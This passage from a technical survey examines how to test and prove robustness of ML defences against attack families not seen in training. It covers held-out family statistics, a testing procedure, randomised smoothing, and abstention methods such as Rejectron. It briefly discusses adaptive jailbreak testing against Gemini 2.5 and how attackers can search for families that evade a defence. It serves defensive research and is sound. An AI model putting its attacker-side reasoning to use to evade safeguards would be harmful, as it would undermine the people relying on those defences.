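Both baselines made errors even though they use designs that had worked well in earlier contests, which shows why organisers need to keep replacing the attacks. But the recordings had also changed, from studio speech to ordinary audiobook recordings, so the new attacks may not account for all of the errors.

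The best results somewhat overstate how well the systems performed. In the weeks before the final submission, teams could submit up to four times a day and see their scores on part of the final test data. The equal error rate also uses a threshold chosen after the answers are known. When Wang and colleagues applied a threshold fixed in advance, the top systems in both categories accepted nearly every fake, because their scores weren't on the scale that the threshold assumed. The contest had encouraged teams to adjust their scores to that scale but didn't require it.

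The attacks were also less separate than the three lists suggest, because at least seven of the sixteen final attacks build on an attack from the tuning set. But this doesn't always make an attack easier to catch. The system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reached an equal error rate of 3.60% overall, and from 0.48% to 7.74% on individual attacks. The hardest attack used the same speech generator as one of the tuning attacks, while the easiest used a generator that appears nowhere else in the contest. Similarity was an equally poor predictor of results on the held-out biases in consistency training.

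### How many families are enough

Suppose a defence stops every held-out family. What does that tell us about families nobody has tried? Assume for now that the tested families are independent random draws from all the families that the defence will face. If a share p of those would succeed, the chance that none of n tested families succeeds is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean result is 5%, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A larger p would make a clean result even less likely.

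| Families tested, none successful | Up to this share of families could succeed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

AdvGuard's near-perfect result on four families is therefore compatible with failure against half of all families. Nayan and colleagues used about 2,000 networks in each test, enough to measure detection within a family precisely, but they tested only four families. If one of twelve families evades detection instead of none, the limit rises from 22% to 34%.

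Even these limits are optimistic when the attack families resemble each other. Researchers usually test attacks that have public code, and these are often based on one another. If twelve families are variations on four ideas, the relevant limit is closer to 53% than to 22%.

The calculation does not apply to an attacker who can choose which family to use, because the limit describes the share of families that succeed and the attacker needs only one. If 2% of families would succeed against some defence, a developer who tests 59 families at random has a 30% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it every time. An attacker who studies the defence might not need 100 attempts. The calculation also does not cover families invented after the test.

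### Running the test

These results suggest a procedure for testing a defence.

1. Divide the attack families into three groups before training starts. Use one group for training, one for choosing between versions of the defence and setting its threshold, and one for a single final test. Keep templates, source documents and attack-writing programs from crossing between groups.
2. State how the groups differ, especially in the features that the defence relies on. For a detector that looks for runs of similar queries, four ways of writing such runs are a weak test.
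3. Include harmless inputs that look like each kind of attack, such as disguised text with an innocent message, along with ordinary traffic from real users.
4. Fix the threshold, then report detection for every family, the worst one first, next to the false alarm rate. Use several variants from each family.
5. Retire a family from the final group once its results have influenced the defence. It can move to the training group, and a new family takes its place.
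6. Give some testers the finished defence and time to build attacks against it, and report how much effort they needed.

Retiring families matters because choosing the version that scores best on a test inflates its score, even if nobody trains on the test. Akhi's results had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs that differed only in their random starting values. If a developer makes ten equally good versions with that much variation and keeps the highest scorer, that version will score about five points above their average. The advantage would largely disappear on a fresh family.

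The sixth step tests a defence against attackers who adapt to it, which the first five steps can't do. Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure resistance to such attackers, and Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published jailbreaks that nobody had adjusted to the detector. Against Gemini 2.5, old attacks succeeded far less often than attacks that the testers had adapted to it. Testing on held-out attack families is still useful because it shows whether a defence has learned more than its training examples, and it is quick enough to run on every version. Adaptive testing is slower, and its result depends on the testers' skill and budget.

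A defence usually improves when it trains on more kinds of attack, so holding families back for testing tends to weaken it. A developer can run the test first and then train the released version on every family. But the test result then applies to an earlier model, and the developer has no unseen families left to test the released version on.

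## What can be proved about attacks not known in advance

Held-out tests measure a defence only against attacks that somebody has already built. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but it has to assume something about them. Suppose two rules agree on every training example but disagree on a new input. A model that has to answer will be wrong under one of the rules, and the training data can't show which rule is true. An attacker who may submit anything can keep choosing inputs on which the rules disagree.

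A guarantee is therefore possible only if the attacker is limited or the model can abstain. Limiting the attacker may not be enough on its own, since no classifier in the toy problem could resist both attacks, even though each was tightly limited.

### Certified radii

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size alters the model's answer. Randomised smoothing builds such a defence from an ordinary image network.

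1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, and let the network classify the result.
2. Repeat this with many noisy copies.
3. Answer with the most common class.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same under every ℓ2 change smaller than:

**R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))**

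Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. (In practice the two probabilities are estimates from a sample, so the method uses cautious values and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.)

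The proof works because altering the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the cloud still mostly overlaps the original. The "cat" vote falls fastest if the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, with 90% of the copies on the "cat" side, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image, so no smaller change can bring the vote down to a tie.

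These vote shares can't support a larger guarantee. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any change bigger than R, some network with the same shares would switch its answer. The developer's own network might resist that change, but this method can't prove that it would.

The next table gives results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the listed value.

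| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change one pixel value by 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by only a third of a level. The ℓ∞ attacks in earlier experiments could change each value by up to 4 or 8 levels.

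*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, but the developer still has to choose the shape in advance. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that smoothing requires knowing the perturbation set even when the model is answering, because the noise has to match it.

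### A bound with an unknown term

Another approach limits how different the future attack can be from the training attacks, without fixing the shape of the change. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained image networks partly on attacks computed against other, fixed networks. This discourages gradient masking. To analyse the method, they borrowed a bound from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then have to work on another:

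**loss under the future attack ≤ training loss + discrepancy + terms that shrink as the training set grows**

The discrepancy measures how differently the attacks affect agreement between networks. Any two networks the developer might train will give the same answer on some fraction of inputs altered by a training attack, and on a possibly different fraction of inputs altered by the future attack. The discrepancy is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of networks, averaged over the training attacks. It is small when a network that handles the training attacks better than another also handles the future attack better.

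Suppose a model gets 10% of noisy training pictures wrong and the future attack is rotation. If some pair of networks agrees on 95% of noisy pictures but only 60% of rotated ones, the discrepancy is at least 0.35, so the bound can't rule out a 45% error rate on rotated pictures.

A developer can't measure this term without examples from the future attack. The examples don't need labels, since the discrepancy depends only on agreement between networks. But the developer still has to search every pair of networks for the largest gap. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that this takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

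For large networks, the discrepancy term is probably also too big to be useful. If noisy and rotated pictures are easy to tell apart, a flexible class of networks should contain two that agree on nearly all the noisy pictures and disagree on nearly all the rotated ones. The discrepancy is then close to 1, and the bound allows almost any error rate. The bounds behind variation regularisation and the output-distance penalty have a similar limitation, since each contains a quantity that depends on the unknown attack.

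Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a small change can take an attack outside a threat model. They rotated handwritten digits by 20 degrees and then applied the ℓ∞ attack that Mądry and colleagues' network had been trained to resist. The network classified 65% of these digits correctly, compared with more than 95% of digits that were only rotated. When they also flipped five random pixels in each picture, accuracy fell below 50%.

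### Learning from the attacker

Montasser and colleagues asked what a learner can achieve without knowing the perturbation set if it can observe an attacker. In the easiest case, the attacker is perfect. Given a model and a labelled input, it either returns an allowed change that fools the model or confirms that none exists. A learner with enough examples can gain protection against the whole perturbation set by correcting the model until the attacker finds no such change for any training example. But someone must still build the perturbation set into the attacker, and practical attackers are not perfect.

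With an imperfect attacker, the learner can still limit the number of successful attacks. Suppose it has 1,024 candidate rules, one of which is correct on every altered input, and answers by majority vote. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner receives the correct answer and discards every rule that was wrong, which is at least half of those left. After ten successful attacks, only the correct rule remains, so no further attack can succeed.

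This limit holds even if the attacker changes method after every attempt. The process resembles patching in rounds, but with a known maximum number of rounds. For other classes of rules, the maximum is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make. This number can be very large. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 billion rules, so the same halving argument gives a limit of 16 billion successful attacks.

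A developer who wants to finish training before releasing a model can use a survival rule instead. The attacker attacks one fresh example at a time, and the learner updates the model after every success. Training stops when a version has survived this many attacks in a row:

**(1/ε) × ln(L/δ)**

L is the limit on successful attacks, ε is the success rate the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If L is 10 and both ε and δ are 5%, the model has to survive about 106 attacks (20 × ln 200).

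A version that the attacker can fool more than 5% of the time has less than a 0.44% chance of surviving 106 attacks. The learner goes through at most 11 versions, so the chance that any bad one survives by luck is less than 4.8%. (For a single fixed model, 59 attacks would be enough, by the same calculation that gave 59 attack families in held-out testing.)

The guarantee covers only the attacker the model survived. That attacker may tailor each attack to the current model, as long as it follows the same procedure. If it switches to another method, the 106 failures are no longer a sample of what it does. KataGo's defences failed in this way against newly trained opponents.

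In principle, a developer could treat training a new opponent as the attack. Each opponent takes 293 GPU-days to train, so 106 attempts would take about 31,000 GPU-days, even if none succeeded. Montasser and colleagues leave open when protection against an attacker used in training extends to a different one. They also acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

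Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the attacker to submit any inputs, however different from the training examples. In return, the model may abstain, and it sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

The learner needs to be able to abstain, because otherwise it would have to guess on inputs that the training data leaves undecided. It also needs access to the test inputs, because an attacker could find one input it gets wrong and submit thousands of near-copies. Each copy may look normal, so the learner could miss the attack if it can't see how many there are.

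Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with it on every training example but disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such rival exists.

Suppose a machine runs safely when its pressure is within some unknown range. In 10,000 labelled readings, every reading from 40 to 60 was safe, and the nearest unsafe ones were 35 and 66. The trained classifier labels readings from 40 to 60 as safe. An attacker replaces 3,000 of 10,000 test readings with 63. A second classifier that labels readings from 40 to 65 as safe also fits all the training data, but it disagrees with the first on those 3,000 readings, so Rejectron rejects everything between 60 and 65.

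It would still correctly answer "unsafe" to a reading of 90, because a range that included both 60 and 90 would also include 66, which is unsafe.

Rejectron limits two rates. One is the share of test inputs that it answers wrongly. The true rule is itself a possible rival, so if the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs, the search would not have stopped. The other is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. No training example fell in a rejected region, so with enough training data, few new ordinary inputs will fall there either. With probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most:

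**ε = √(2d × log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n**

Here n is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For ranges on a line, d is 2, so with 10,000 readings and δ at 5%, both rates are at most 7.6%. If the attacker had submitted only 500 readings with the value 63, Rejectron could have accepted and mislabeled all of them, because they would make up 5% of the batch, which is within the limit.

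The guarantee doesn't limit how many altered inputs the model rejects, so the model may reject all of them. In the pressure example, the attacker altered 30% of the readings, so the model could reject up to 37.6% of the batch.

The true rule also has to stay the same and belong to the class being trained. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule in the class still makes 2% errors on both the training and test data, no method can guarantee that both rates will be below 5%. Complex models need a lot of data even without such errors. By this formula, limiting both rates to 10% with a VC dimension of one million would take nearly 7 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. They also prove that for some classes the error can't shrink faster than √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data.

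They tested a much simpler version on handwritten letters. One network learned to recognize eight lower-case letters, and another learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, so that the system could reject inputs that looked typical of the test set. In one test, half the inputs were near-copies of a few letters that the first network had misread. In another, half were capitals. With a suitable threshold, the system kept both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low in both tests. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that doesn't use the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals and 76.8% in the test with near-copies.

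### Later work on abstention

Rejectron assumes that training always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be impractical even for simple classes. Klivans and colleagues proved that, if nothing is known about the training inputs, accepting or rejecting the whole test set is as hard as judging each input, because an efficient method for either task yields an efficient method for the other. For halfspaces, both tasks are at least as hard as a learning problem for which no efficient method was known when the paper appeared in May 2026. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner, before it sees the test set, obtain labels for inputs it chooses.

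Efficient methods also exist when the training inputs follow a simple, known pattern, which photographs and prompts do not. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes such methods exponentially faster for several classes of rules, on inputs such as uniformly random bit strings or Gaussian noise.

Their bound also shows what happens if the true labels drift. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on the training and test data. If no more than a share η of ordinary inputs may be rejected, then:

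**share of test inputs answered wrongly ≤ that rule's test error + (that rule's training error + the lowest training error of any rule) / η + a small term**

If all three errors are 1% and η is 10%, the limit is 1% + 2% / 0.1 = 21%, plus the small term. Rejecting up to 20% of ordinary inputs lowers the limit to 11%, plus the small term.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that act in many steps, such as a self-driving car in a new city. In the training environment, the learner sees the situations an expert encounters and the actions the expert takes. In the new environment, it sees only the situations, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands. The learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a set of other policies that fit them equally well would act differently.

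With enough data, the system rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. The number of rivals doesn't depend on the length of the task. For a typical setting (95% confidence and a tolerance of 5%), the construction needs at most 280 rivals, which is a lot if each is a large network.

### What the guarantees cost

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Price |
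|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The change stays within an ℓ2 radius | The answer doesn't change | Many noisy copies for each answer, and lower accuracy |
| Domain-adaptation bound | The future attack has a small discrepancy from the training attacks | Limited loss under the future attack | Examples of the future attack and an intractable search |
| Learning from a perfect attacker | The attacker finds every misleading input in the perturbation set | Few errors under any attack in that set | An attacker that rarely exists |
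| Limiting successful attacks | Some rule in the class is always right, and the learner sees the true answer after each success | A maximum number of successes, even if the attacker changes method | Real failures along the way, and a huge maximum for large networks |
| Survival rule | The attacker keeps the same method, and some rule in the class always resists it | A low success rate for that attacker | A long run of attacks, starting again after each success |
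| Rejectron | The true rule stays the same and belongs to the class, and test inputs arrive in a batch | Few wrong answers and few rejections of ordinary inputs | Possible rejection of every altered input, and a great deal of data |

Only randomised smoothing provides its full guarantee with large networks, because the proof uses only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The method suits images better than text because text is made of discrete units.

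Developers can use parts of two other methods. The testing half of the survival rule works with a model of any size. A developer can freeze the model, run one attack on fresh inputs, and calculate a limit on that attack's future success rate. A large network can also learn to tell training inputs from test inputs, as in the experiment with letters, but Rejectron's guarantee doesn't apply to that shortcut. This check also needs a batch of test inputs, so it can't be run before each reply in a chatbot that has to answer at once, though the developer could run it each day on the prompts already answered.
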